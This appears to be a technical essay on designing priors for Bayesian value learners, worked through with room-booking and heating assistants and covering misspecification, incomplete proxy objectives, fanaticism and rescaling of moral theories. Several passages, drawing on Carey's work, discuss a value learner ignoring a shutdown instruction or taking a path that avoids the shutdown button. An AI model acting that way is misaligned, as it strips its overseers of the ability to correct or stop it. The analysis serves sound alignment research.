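An assistant with an even prior from −2 to 2 would do much better on the same 100 choices. Its posterior would centre near −1 with a standard deviation of about 0.23. The mistaken assistant's posterior is about six times narrower, with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a narrow posterior is no evidence that the prior included the truth.

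The assistant can't detect the problem from its own expectations either. Lindley cites a theorem by Philip Dawid that every Bayesian gives probability one to being well calibrated, meaning that events forecast with a given probability happen about that often. But, as Lindley notes, this probability is the Bayesian's own. Someone else could notice that the model predicts the guest will take the quieter room at least half the time, while the guest actually takes it 27 times in 100, but Bayes' rule doesn't include that comparison.

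Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior becomes confined to a set as observations accumulate. This set depends on the model, the support of the prior and the true distribution of the observations. It may contain more than one point, and the posterior need not converge to any distribution over it.

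A variant of the room example has both features. The guest is indifferent, with θ = 0, and the designer lists only −1 and 1, with equal probability. The two candidates have the same divergence. The odds of 1 against −1 rise by a factor of e each time the guest takes the quieter room and fall by the same factor each time the guest takes the noisier one, so the log odds are a random walk with no drift. After 100 choices there is about a 62 per cent chance that the assistant gives more than 99 per cent probability to one of the two wrong candidates. Given enough choices, it will repeatedly swing from near-certainty about one to near-certainty about the other.

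This can't happen if the candidates fill an interval, because the divergence in the logistic model then has a single lowest point. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which a misspecified posterior converges to one point, and found that exponential models, which include the logistic model, are well behaved under mild assumptions. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to models with infinitely many parameters, such as one where the guest's taste for quiet can follow any curve. Their main theorem requires independent observations, enough prior probability near the distribution with the smallest divergence, and a limit on the model's complexity. If these hold, the posterior gathers around that distribution, whether or not it is the true one.

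Independence is the assumption that a working assistant is most likely to break, because its own bookings can affect which choices it sees. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) note in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that the actions of an agent in this position sometimes never converge. The calculation above applies to a guest who faces the same kind of choice each time.

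Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that if a value learner has a wrong reward function or a wrong prior, its posterior "will not converge toward the true value", which can lead it to ignore an instruction to shut down. Carey's worked examples all involve a sign error in the reward function. The claim is too broad for priors, because an agent with a badly lopsided prior can still recover if that prior gives the truth a little probability.

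### What it costs to include a candidate

Suppose the designer moves 1 per cent of the prior to θ = −1 and shrinks the rest in proportion. Log loss is one measure of how this affects the agent's predictions. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened. Since 99 per cent of the new prior is a copy of the old one, the new prior gives any record of choices at least 0.99 times the probability that the old one did. Its total log loss over the whole record is therefore higher by at most −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, however many choices the guest makes.

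If the guest has θ = −1, the new prior's total log loss exceeds that of an agent that knew θ from the start by at most −ln 0.01, or about 4.6 nats. The old prior's excess loss grows by at least 0.111 nats per choice on average, with no upper limit.

The new candidate also catches up quickly. Each time the guest takes the noisier room, the log odds of θ = −1 against θ = 0 rise by 0.380, and each time the guest takes the quieter room, they fall by 0.620. Given this guest's habits, they rise by an average of 0.111 per choice. If the other 99 per cent of the prior is all on θ = 0, the strongest rival in the designer's range, the log odds start at −ln 99, or −4.6, and the two candidates become equally probable after about 41 choices. In a typical record, 30 of those would be for the noisier room and 11 for the quieter. If the new candidate starts with a share of only 10^(−12), it takes about 249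 choices. Each further tenfold reduction in its prior odds adds about 21 choices.

A designer who has overlooked a taste does not know where to put the 1 per cent, but can give the prior full support by spreading it evenly from −2 to 0 and the other 99 per cent evenly from 0 to 2. With this guest, the two halves become equally probable after about 24 typical choices. This is fewer than 41 because little of the 99 per cent lies near θ = 0, and the rest is on values that predict the guest's choices less well.

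The change hardly affects the assistant before it has learned anything. The prior mean of θ falls from 1 to 0.98, so the first booking differs only if an extra unit of quiet costs between 0.98 and 1. The ordinary guest the designer had in mind therefore loses very little.

The argument has two limits. First, log loss measures prediction, but an agent acts on expected utility, where a candidate with a tiny probability can still dominate the average if its utilities are large enough. The range from −2 to 2 prevents this for the room assistant, but a prior without such bounds would need some other protection. Second, a candidate that starts at 10^(−12) needs 249 choices to catch up, which would take about 25 years for a guest who books ten rooms a year. A designer who wants the assistant to be useful therefore has to consider how much probability a region gets, as well as whether it gets any.

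### The case for a finite list

The best argument against full support is that an agent needs only a utility function close to the true one. As with the curves for the value of quiet, an agent that acts on a utility function û within ε of the true one on every outcome loses at most 2ε. Suppose the room assistant's quiet scores run from 0 to 1, and its designer lists the 41 values of θ from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1. A prior on only these values fails the full-support condition, because it gives probability zero to every open interval between neighbouring values. But some listed value is within 0.05 of the guest's θ, so its utility function is within 0.05 of the truth for every room. By acting on it, the assistant would lose at most 0.1 units of price, which the guest would barely notice.

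This reply is right when there is only one parameter, and such a grid is a reasonable choice in that case. The reply becomes harder to apply as the number of parameters grows. A grid with the same spacing for each of the 29 qualities that Shen and colleagues score in radiology summaries would need more than 10^46 candidates.

The bound also requires û to be close on whole outcomes. If a reward function scores single steps and is off by ε at each one, the error over a thousand steps can reach 1,000ε. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a proxy reward is wrong at only one state, which is useful only as a step towards the real goal. Reaching the goal earns M, and the proxy adds M/20 for being at the useful state. After reaching the goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn anything more. The policy with the highest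 average proxy reward therefore stays at the useful state and never goes to the goal.

A more basic difficulty is that the bound assumes the agent acts on û. The bound shows that a good candidate is on the list, but the agent acts on its posterior, which favours the candidate that best predicts the choices it has seen. That candidate may not be the closest in utility.

Suppose a guest has θ = 1, and the designer lists only 0.5 and 2. The candidate 0.5 is closer to the truth for every room with a non-zero quiet score, since its value for each unit of quiet is off by 0.5 and the other candidate's is off by 1. When the guest chooses between equally priced rooms that differ by five units of quiet, they take the quieter room 99.3 per cent of the time. The candidate 2 predicts 99.995 per cent and the candidate 0.5 predicts 92.4 per cent, so their divergences from the guest's true choice probabilities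 are about 0.027 and 0.055 nats. The posterior therefore settles on θ = 2 in the long run. The assistant will then pay 1.9 for an extra unit of quiet that is worth 1 to the guest, a loss of 0.9. Had the posterior settled on 0.5, the assistant would never have lost more than 0.5 on a choice between rooms one unit apart.

A full-support prior on [−2, 2] would have avoided this, because it gives positive probability to values close enough to 1 to predict better than either listed candidate. A finer grid would have helped too. Under the logistic model, a candidate within ε of the truth on every outcome has a divergence of at most ε²/2, so another candidate can overtake it only by predicting the observed choices at least that well. Such a candidate could still be badly wrong about outcomes that none of those choices involved.

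*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a general result of this kind. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss from using one in place of the other. Under any continuous choice model, including the logistic rule, some reward functions that are far apart on this scale produce almost the same behaviour. The proof uses reward functions very close to zero. For example, a guest with θ = 0.001 and one with θ = −0.001 behave almost identically, although their tastes in quiet are opposite. The paper calls such reward functions unlikely and suggests excluding them. They are also harmless for the room assistant, because the price term fixes the scale and confusing those two guests causes almost no loss. The result is more troubling where nothing fixes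 the scale, since a small reward may then be all that the person cares about.

### Attributes that no candidate mentions

A designer may also leave out a whole attribute. If no candidate utility function depends on whether a room has a shared bathroom, the prior in effect gives probability one to a bathroom weight of zero. By the theorem at the start of this section, the weight then stays at zero whatever the guest does, even if the prior has full support over every other weight.

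Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse how bad the outcome can be when a robot's utility function omits some of what a human values. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, each with a lower bound, and the human's utility U is continuous and increases with each attribute. A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are feasible. C is also continuous and increases with each attribute, so once the resources are used up, more of one attribute means less of another. The robot maximises a proxy utility function that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those.

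The first step is to show that if the state converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. If one ended higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in the proxy, which would increase the proxy's value.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which this is ruinous. Suppose that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states in which the human has at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Then, for any u and any such proxy, optimising the proxy eventually brings the human's utility down to u or below, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The proof takes the state in this set that scores best on the proxy. From there the robot can still raise the proxy by lowering the omitted attribute further, so the proxy's maximum must lie outside the set. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, a robot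 can fully optimise some incomplete proxy while the human's utility keeps returning to at least u.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. The best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the system maximises only ad revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, those two reach about 7.1 each, the other two fall to zero and the total drops to 14.1 (own arithmetic). The floor at zero limits the damage here, and the theorem's unlimited losses require an attribute that can fall much further.

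The 2ε bound does not help here. A proxy that ignores well-being may be close to the true utility function in every state the designers have seen, but not in the states the robot pushes the world towards. A designer who estimates ε from familiar outcomes will therefore underestimate it.

How much this matters depends on the theorem's other assumptions. The theorem assumes that the robot either gets arbitrarily close to the best feasible value of the proxy or increases it without limit. It also assumes that the proxy stays the same throughout, whereas a value learner's objective changes with its posterior, though less and less as the posterior settles. A room assistant that picks from a list of ten hotels cannot drive any attribute very low, but an agent that could rebuild the hotels would come much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

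Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two solutions. First, if the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, and the proxy agrees with the human's utility while they stay constant, then any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. This is difficult because the robot must protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. Second, the human can regularly replace the proxy with one that names the attributes that currently matter most. If the robot wastes no resources and moves slowly enough between updates, each step improves the human's utility until the attributes that matter most all matter equally. With this second solution, an omitted attribute returns to the objective only when a person adds it.

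## Deciding what may be left out

Every prior that runs on a real computer leaves something out, so a designer has to decide which omissions are acceptable. This decision matters because an omitted attribute comes back only when a person adds it. Carey argues that a value learner would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter before anyone could rely on it to accept correction, but concedes that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is "quite intractable".

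### The cost of exact updating

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) collects the formal results behind this concession. Cooper proved in 1990 that exact updating is NP-hard in Bayesian networks, which build a large probability distribution out of many small ones. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case. Dagum and Luby later proved that approximating the answer is also NP-hard. For continuous quantities, no algorithm, however slow, can perform exact updating in every case.

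These results concern the worst case. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* explains that Cooper's proof covers arbitrary networks with evidence anywhere in them, and that some classes of network allow much faster calculation. The room assistant is an easy case because it has only one parameter, and a laptop can apply Bayes' rule to thousands of values of θ in a fraction of a second.

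Excluding a region of tastes seldom makes a hard computation easy. If the designer dropped every negative value, the grid for Shen and colleagues' 29 qualities would shrink from more than 10^46 candidates to about 10^38 (own calculation, as are those below unless a source is named). No computer could go through either list. The difficulty comes from the number of parameters, so the designer has to approximate with or without the exclusion.

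Approximate methods can handle very large sets of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applies deep reinforcement learning to an assistance game in Minecraft, where the assistant helps a person build a structure without knowing beforehand what it is. The game has over 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. These goals are all Minecraft structures, though, which is a much narrower range than everything a person might want.

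An approximation can also exclude candidates that the designer meant to keep. An even prior over 10^400 goals gives each one a probability of 10^(−400). The usual 64-bit number format has no positive value below about 5 × 10^(−324), so a program that stored these probabilities directly would round them all to zero. Storing their logarithms avoids this. A more common problem arises when a program draws a sample of candidates from the prior and only reweights that sample as evidence arrives. If a region has prior probability 0.001 and the program draws 1,000 candidates, there is a 37 per cent chance that none lies in the region. In that case, although the prior has full support, the program will always assign the region zero probability unless it draws new candidates later.

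### Slower learning

A wide prior leaves less probability near the truth, and the resulting increase in prediction error grows with the number of parameters. Suppose a designer is unsure only about the signs of 29 weights. If the prior assigns probability w to the correct pattern of signs, the learner's total log loss over the whole record is at most −ln w nats higher than that of a learner that knew the signs from the start. The table gives this maximum for three priors, assuming the signs are independent.

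| Prior probability that a weight is negative | User with no negative weights | User with one | User with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No limit | No limit |
| 1 per cent | 0.29 | 4.9 | 23.3 |
| 50 per cent | 20.1 | 20.1 | 20.1 |

The even prior requires ordinary users to make many choices. A choice between two options supplies at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information, so learning all 29 signs would take at least 29 choices even from someone who never made a mistake. This is a good objection to spreading probability evenly, but a weak one to full support. With 1 per cent on each negative sign, an ordinary user needs to supply almost no extra information, and the learner can still discover a user's one unusual taste. The even prior does better only for users with five or more negative weights.

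Statisticians give similar advice about parameters in general. *Pedantic mode*, part of the guide to Stan, a widely used statistical programming language, describes a warning against uniform priors. For an elasticity, it suggests replacing a uniform distribution from 0 to 1 with a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, which puts about 32 per cent of its probability outside the original limits. A companion entry, *strict or nonsensical parameter bounds*, says it is "very unusual" to be sure of a range unless logic or physics imposes it.

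A hard limit can also distort the answer when the best-fitting value lies well inside it. *Interval constraints affect posterior means*, a post on Stan's user forum, points out that such a limit leaves a maximum likelihood estimate unchanged but changes a Bayesian posterior. A value learner acts on averages over the posterior, so the limits can distort its choices even when the guest's true taste lies within them.

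### Enormous stakes

The objections so far concern belief and prediction. A more serious one concerns action, because expected utility multiplies each candidate's probability by what is at stake under it. Suppose candidate k has probability 2^(−k), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and some action gains 3^k if candidate k is correct. The expected gain is

(1/2 × 3) + (1/4 × 9) + (1/8 × 27) + … = 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375 + …

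Each term is one and a half times the last, so the sum grows without limit. The first ten terms add up to 170 and the first twenty to about 9,970. The candidates after the twentieth still add an unlimited amount, although together they have less than one millionth of the probability. If the action gains under odd-numbered candidates and loses under even-numbered ones, the running total swings between ever larger positive and negative values, so the expected gain is undefined.

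Even two candidates can cause trouble if one has probability 10^(−6) and stakes of 10^9, while the other is nearly certain and has stakes of 1. The unlikely candidate contributes 1,000 to the expected utility and the likely one contributes about 1, so the agent acts on the unlikely one. Evidence could correct this by making the unlikely candidate a thousand times less probable, which takes 6.9 nats. The room assistant gained 0.111 nats per choice when learning to tell θ = −1 from θ = 0, and at that rate the correction would take about 62 choices. But if the two candidates disagree only about outcomes that the person never chooses between, observing more choices won't help.

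De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proves a theorem of this kind about an agent that is uncertain about its environment. The agent acts, the environment returns a perception, and the cycle repeats for ever. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The prior gives positive probability to every computable environment, and a program can calculate a positive lower bound on each of these probabilities.
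2. Utility depends only on the sequence of perceptions.
3. Utility is "computably unbounded" from above, which means that a program can find opening sequences of perceptions, consistent with what the agent has already seen, that guarantee utility above any given number.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, expected utility is always undefined. The proof constructs environments that reproduce everything the agent has seen and then deliver a fixed sequence of perceptions, whatever the agent does. The utility of these environments grows faster than any computable function, but their probabilities have computable lower bounds and so can't shrink fast enough to compensate. Utility times probability is therefore at least 1 infinitely often, and the sum cannot converge. Evidence doesn't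 help, since environments that fit the record never become less probable.

The theorem assumes one known utility function and many environments, so it does not apply directly to a prior over utility functions, but it does show that combining broad support with unbounded utility can cause problems. De Blanc lists four ways out: a utility function that depends on something other than perceptions, an uncomputable utility function, a smaller set of environments, and a bounded utility function. He suggests the last may be simplest.

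The room assistant can fail if its prior falls off too slowly at large values of θ. If θ can be any real number, normal and Cauchy distributions both give every interval positive probability. The normal distribution has a finite average, but the Cauchy has none because its density falls off only as 1/θ². With a Cauchy prior, if the guest first chooses the quieter of two equally priced rooms, the posterior average of θ becomes infinite, and the assistant will pay any price for a little more quiet. Once the guest has also chosen a noisier room, the average is finite, because the logistic likelihoods of the two choices shrink exponentially in opposite directions. A normal prior has full support and avoids this problem from the start.

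### Fanaticism

Philosophers meet the same difficulty when they ask how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. Tiny credences in theories with huge stakes largely determine what to do, a problem that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) call *fanaticism* in *Moral Uncertainty*. In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does mild harm. He gives 99 per cent credence to utilitarianism, on which lying is better by 9.99 units, and 1 per cent to an absolutist theory on which no consequences can justify a lie. If the second theory makes lying infinitely bad, the expected value of lying is minus infinity, and Doug must let the ten people die.

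MacAskill and colleagues discuss a reply, which they attribute to Jacob Ross, that nobody should give a positive ordinary probability to a theory that swamps all the others. They reject it for much the same reason that Lindley gave for Cromwell's rule, and they describe evidence that could favour such a theory. In their example, Doug ought to take absolutism more seriously if all his intellectual peers came to accept it after long reflection.

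Accepting the result doesn't work either. Doug should also give some credence to a theory on which *failing* to save the ten is infinitely wrong. Each option then has some chance of being infinitely good and some chance of being infinitely bad, so its expected value is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues answer mainly that ordinary uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, and they think no wholly satisfactory solution exists. *Accounting for Context* (2026), which studies how an AI system's confidence in ethical theories might vary with the situation, lists fanaticism as an open problem.

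### Putting candidates on one scale

A natural remedy is to rescale every candidate so that its worst outcome has utility 0 and its best has utility 1. A candidate with probability 10^(−6) can then add at most 10^(−6) to the expected difference in utility between two actions. But the rescaling assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally under every candidate. We cannot confirm this from preferences alone, because they do not fix a utility function's scale. A statement such as "the stakes are 10^9 under one candidate and 1 under another" is meaningless without a shared unit. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) gives an example in which one theory is measured in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", so a sum weighted by credence gives the second far too much influence.

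Every candidate in the room assistant example values one unit of price at −1, so the candidates share a unit, which rescaling would destroy. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The average is 1, so the assistant should pay up to 1 for a unit of quiet. Suppose we then divide each candidate by the standard deviation of its utility over the available rooms, where price and quiet vary independently and each has variance 1. The standard deviation is √5 for θ = 2 and 1 for θ = 0. After the division, the assistant will pay at most 2/(1 + √5), or about 0.62. It undervalues quiet because the division gives a guest who cares about both price and quiet less weight than a guest who cares only about price.

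Moral theories often lack a shared unit. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the average. MacAskill and colleagues point out that if the two theories have equal stakes in a world with one person, the total view dominates nearly every real decision about population, whereas the average view dominates if they have equal stakes in a world with 10^100 people. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, similarly points out that a fixed exchange rate that looks sensible for today's population could make average well-being irrelevant once technology allowed a much larger population.

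When no fact settles the scale, a designer can still aim to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence. Ted Lockhart proposed giving all theories the same range from best to worst, which is the 0-to-1 rescaling again. MacAskill and colleagues show that this favours theories that sort options into two groups. In their example, Sophie gives 99 per cent credence to a utilitarian theory whose best outcome is saving 10 billion lives and whose worst is forcing 10 billion people into agony, and 1 per cent to an absolutist theory. With equal ranges, a lie under the absolutist theory is as bad as forcing 10 billion people into agony under the utilitarian one. Sophie is therefore forbidden to lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism drops to 0.000001 per cent.

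They prefer to equalise variance rather than range, and an example shows the difference. Suppose there are 1,000 options. Theory A gives 499 of them the value 0, 499 the value 1, one the value 1,000 and one the value −1,000. Theory B gives half the options 0 and the other half 1. An agent with 99 per cent credence in A must choose between two ordinary options that differ by 1 under each theory, in opposite directions. If the ranges are equalised, that difference, weighted by credence, is 0.0005 under A and 0.01 under B, so the agent follows B. If the variances are equalised, it is 0.0221 under A and 0.0200 under B, so the agent follows A by a narrow margin. The result depends on which options the designer includes when calculating the variance. Without the two extreme options, A and B would have the same variance, and A would outweigh B by 99 to 1.

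Ecoffet and Lehman adapt equal variance to agents that make many decisions in a row by averaging the variance over the states the agent encounters. They also test a voting method that gives every theory the same budget of votes. Under that method, raising the stakes for one theory need not increase its influence, and a compromise that no theory ranks first can never win. They cite Kenneth Arrow's theorem to explain why no method is perfect. Any deterministic rule that isn't a dictatorship must either sometimes choose an option that every theory ranks below another, or let adding a new option change the choice between two old ones.

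The remaining option is to treat the scale as unknown too. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that Doug split his utilitarian credence between two ways of matching utilitarianism's scale to absolutism's. Utilitarianism favours the lie on both. If saving a life matters equally on both theories, the absolutist's objection to lying still far outweighs the ten lives. If a lie matters equally on both instead, the ten lives far outweigh the objection. Doug should then lie as long as he gives the second version at least one ninety-ninth as much credence as absolutism. This works for Doug, but a prior that spreads probability over ever larger scales would bring the divergent sum back. I would therefore keep a real shared unit where one exists, and use equal variance only where none does.

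### Believing and permitting

Some designers will want to leave out a candidate because it is repugnant. For example, a few guests might enjoy having other guests turned away. The utility function can represent this with a term s × displaced, where "displaced" is 1 if the booking takes someone else's room and 0 otherwise. A designer who thinks no assistant should satisfy this wish may set s to zero in every candidate.

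Excluding s does not protect anyone from being displaced. Suppose a guest has θ = 0 and s = 1, and the rooms that displace someone are also one unit quieter. At equal prices, the guest takes those rooms 73 per cent of the time. An assistant without s concludes that θ = 1. It keeps displacing people, because those rooms are quieter, and it will also pay 0.9 for an extra unit of quiet that the guest does not want. An assistant that includes s cannot tell at first whether the guest wants quiet or wants to displace people, but it can after seeing choices in which a quieter room displaces nobody.

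The prior describes what the guest might want. A separate rule against displacing guests limits what the assistant may do about those wants, whatever the prior contains. The designer can go further and let the assistant use s to interpret choices while maximising only −price + θ × quiet. The wish then gets no weight, even when the assistant is choosing among permitted rooms.

Using the prior as a safeguard has some merit. If s is zero in every candidate, nobody can use faked evidence to persuade the assistant to pursue displacement for its own sake. A rule on action, unlike a zero in the prior, leaves the agent with a reason to get round it. In one of Carey's games, the agent has a faulty reward function 10 per cent of the time, and no human policy earns a positive expected reward. Hard-coding the agent to obey a shutdown instruction makes an expected reward of 0.9 possible, but the losses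 return if the agent can take a path that avoids the shutdown button.

Even so, the case for a rule on action is stronger. Carey notes that engineers could verify one small module more easily than an entire prior. Neth considers a related idea, giving an agent a deliberately inaccurate model of human psychology so that it will defer. He calls this unpromising because errors in the model can stop the agent from deferring. The displacement example shows how a false belief about people causes errors elsewhere. Leaving s out of what the assistant maximises removes its motive to get round the rule, and does not require a false belief.

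### A floor under every probability

Full support keeps a region's probability above zero but lets it fall towards zero as evidence accumulates. Stuart Armstrong has considered a stronger safeguard, in which no plausible reward function's probability may fall below a fixed floor ε. There can then be at most 1/ε candidates, since otherwise their probabilities would total more than one. The proposal therefore requires a finite list of candidates, or a division of the parameter space into finitely many regions.

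The main objection to a probability floor is that the agent will never stop making mistakes. Suppose the room assistant is otherwise certain that θ = −1, but a floor keeps 5 per cent on θ = 2. Its average is then −0.85. The guest would pay up to 1 to avoid a unit of quiet, but the assistant will pay only 0.85. If price differences are spread evenly from −2 to 2, it makes the wrong choice in about 4 per cent of bookings and loses an average of 0.075 each time. Each loss is small, but the total grows in proportion to the number of bookings. With a floor of 10^(−6) on a candidate with stakes of 10^9, that unlikely candidate would dominate the agent's choices permanently, because evidence could not lower its probability below the floor.

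Armstrong intended the floor for a different purpose. Two moral theories may each imply that the other's recommended outcome is a million times worse than its own, even though a person today would be happy with either outcome. He wanted a permanent core of several theories for judging how bad an error would be, not for guiding the agent's decisions. The objection does not apply to a floor used only for evaluation.

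A floor can also be correct for decisions if the person's tastes change. Suppose that before each choice, the guest's taste is redrawn from the prior with probability h. Bayes' rule then keeps each candidate's probability, just before the choice, at or above h times its prior probability. The agent still errs when the taste hasn't changed, but it recovers much faster when it has. The designer should set h from how often tastes change, and should not raise it just to be cautious.

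### A rule for exclusions

A designer may give a candidate utility function zero probability if it is logically impossible, if it represents the same preferences as a candidate already in the prior, or if leaving it out causes a loss that the designer can bound and accept. The last condition requires the prior to include another candidate that assigns similar utility to every outcome the agent can bring about. The designer must also check that the learner would settle on that similar candidate, since one further from the truth may predict the observed choices better. All other candidates should stay in the prior, with low probability if they are unlikely.

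| Candidate for the room assistant | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The guest strictly prefers each of two rooms to the other | Exclude | It contradicts itself |
| The same utility function plus a constant | Exclude | The preferences are the same |
| Values of θ between grid points 0.1 apart | May exclude | With quiet scores from 0 to 1, acting on the nearest listed value loses at most 0.1 |
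| θ below 0 | Keep, with low probability | For a guest with θ = −1, the nearest other value is wrong by 1 per unit of quiet |
| The guest wants others turned away | Keep, and forbid the bookings | Without it, the assistant misreads the guest's choices |
| θ above 2 or below −2 | Keep, with probability that falls quickly | Nothing makes such tastes impossible |

The last row is also an objection to the room example. The limits of −2 and 2 keep the arithmetic simple, but a guest who has not slept for two days might well pay three units of price for one unit of quiet. A better prior would extend past both limits and still decrease fast enough to keep the average of θ finite.

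## Writing down a prior that meets the condition

After deciding which utility functions to keep, a designer writes the prior by choosing how to describe an outcome, then which functions of that description count as candidates, and finally how to spread probability over them. Most discussion of priors concerns the probabilities, but a mistake in either of the first two choices can exclude a person's utility function as completely as giving it zero probability, and no distribution over the remaining candidates can restore it.

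The designer starts by choosing how to describe outcomes, because no candidate utility function can distinguish two outcomes with the same description. Benavoli and colleagues describe states of the world and outcomes as lists of numbers, then use a neural network or a kernel-based model to learn utility as a continuous function of those numbers. If the description omits an attribute, such as whether the bathroom is shared, the model can't take it into account, however flexible it is. Before choosing any probabilities, the designer can look for pairs of outcomes that somebody might value differently and check that their descriptions differ.

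### From parameters to functions

The candidates usually come from a family of functions with adjustable parameters. Let u_θ be the utility function with parameter θ, and let the distance between two utility functions be their largest difference over all outcomes. If a small change in θ changes u_θ only slightly at every outcome, and the prior on θ has full support, then the support of the resulting prior on utility functions is the *closure* of the family. The closure contains every function the family can express and every function it can approximate arbitrarily closely.

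This holds because, if f is in the closure, any ball around f contains some u_θ and the functions for all parameters sufficiently close to θ. Those parameters form an open region with positive probability, so the ball has positive probability. If f is outside the closure, some ball around f contains no function from the family, so that ball has probability zero.

This result does not depend on the shape of the prior on θ. Replacing one full-support prior with another, even one a hundred times wider, adds no utility function outside the closure to the support. Full support over parameters therefore gives full support over utility functions only if the family can approximate all of them.

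### A heating assistant with linear features

Suppose an assistant sets a room's temperature x, from −1 (coldest) to 1 (hottest). The person's utility is −x², so they like 0 best and the two extremes least. The designer uses x as the only feature, and the candidate utility functions are the straight lines a + bx. The priors on a and b are independent Gaussians, so the joint prior has full support over the plane of pairs (a, b).

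Every line with b ≠ 0 is highest at an endpoint, and both endpoints give the person a utility of −1, the lowest possible. The assistant acts on the average of its candidates, which is also a line, so it chooses an endpoint unless the average slope is exactly zero. Setting the thermostat at random would do better, with an average utility of −1/3 (this report's own calculation, as are those below unless a source is named).

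The best-fitting line is the constant −1/2, which is off by 1/2 at −1, 0 and 1. Any line a + bx has an error of −a at 0, and its errors at −1 and 1 average −1 − a. These two numbers differ by 1, so at least one of the three errors is 1/2 or more in size. The prior therefore gives probability zero to the set of all functions less than 1/2 away from the truth.

More evidence doesn't help. Suppose the person repeatedly chooses between 0 and 1 and, under the logistic choice model, takes 0 about 73 per cent of the time. A line with slope −1 predicts this frequency exactly, because it also rates 0 one unit better than 1. The assistant becomes sure of that slope and sets the temperature to −1. If the choices had been between 0 and −1, it would have learned a slope of 1 and chosen the hottest setting. If it sees both kinds of choice equally often, the best-predicting slope is 0, and small chance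 imbalances in the record determine which extreme the person gets.

A Bayesian method still excludes a participant's true preference model if the family of candidates never contained it. *Preference Construction* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian method for interviewing people about their preferences, overlooks this when it claims that the Bayesian approach eliminates the risk of excluding the true model. The claim is fair in comparison with methods that turn each answer into a hard constraint, since one careless answer can then rule out the true model.

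The designer of the heating assistant can fix this case by adding x² as a feature, but the new family still leaves functions out. For a person with utility −|x|, the nearest quadratic is −x² − 1/8, which is off by at most 1/8. That error is harmless because both functions peak at 0, but any finite list of features leaves some functions out. The weighted sums of finitely many features already form a closed set, so taking the closure adds nothing.

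A designer can cover every continuous function on [−1, 1] by leaving the number of features open. The designer gives polynomials of degree d a total probability of 1/2^(d+1), for d = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and puts independent normal distributions on the coefficients for each degree. Weierstrass proved that some polynomial comes within any given distance of any continuous function on a closed interval. That polynomial's degree has positive probability, and so does the set of polynomials of that degree whose coefficients are similar enough to stay within the same distance.

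A designer can check a family of candidate utility functions by writing down the utility functions of several plausible people by hand and computing how far each is from the nearest candidate. For linear families this is a linear programme, which ordinary software solves quickly. If the distance is large and the nearest candidate recommends something the person would hate, the designer should change the family before adjusting the prior.

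### Lists and weights

The closure result settles the simplest families at once.

| Prior | Utility functions in its support | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Finite list | The functions on the list | All others, however close |
| Weights in a box | Weighted sums with every weight inside its limits | Stronger tastes, and shapes the features can't express |
| Weights on a sphere | Weighted sums of one fixed overall strength | Indifference, differences in strength, and shapes the features can't express |
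| Gaussian weights | All weighted sums | Shapes the features can't express |

Gaussian priors on reward weights are common in recent work. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), which infers a language model's objectives from preferences between its outputs, gives every weight a mean of zero and the same variance, to represent a belief that no feature matters more than another. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, also use a Gaussian prior and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features known in advance. They note that a separate learning step can supply those features, in which case the feature learner, not the prior on the weights, determines which reward functions are possible.

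Vuorio and colleagues also show why a prior on weights needs care where the evidence provides no information. In their example, an expert opens one of two doors. The reward is 10 if the door hides gold and −100 if it hides a tiger, and listening for the tiger first has a reward of −1. The expert knows where the tiger is and so never listens. An agent that doesn't know gets an average of −45 if it imitates the expert by opening a door at random, and 9 if it listens first (ignoring discounting and assuming that listening always works). The demonstrations contain no information about the reward for listening, so Vuorio and colleagues give that reward its own prior.

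A Gaussian centred on zero affects choices, even though it may look neutral. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, used one as a baseline for predicting choices before observing any. It was right 25.8 per cent of the time for journeys between Swiss cities, whereas random guessing would score 35 per cent. They explain that averaging over such a prior favours options with extreme attribute values. The heating assistant behaves in the same way, because every sloping line is highest at an extreme.

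### Sparse priors

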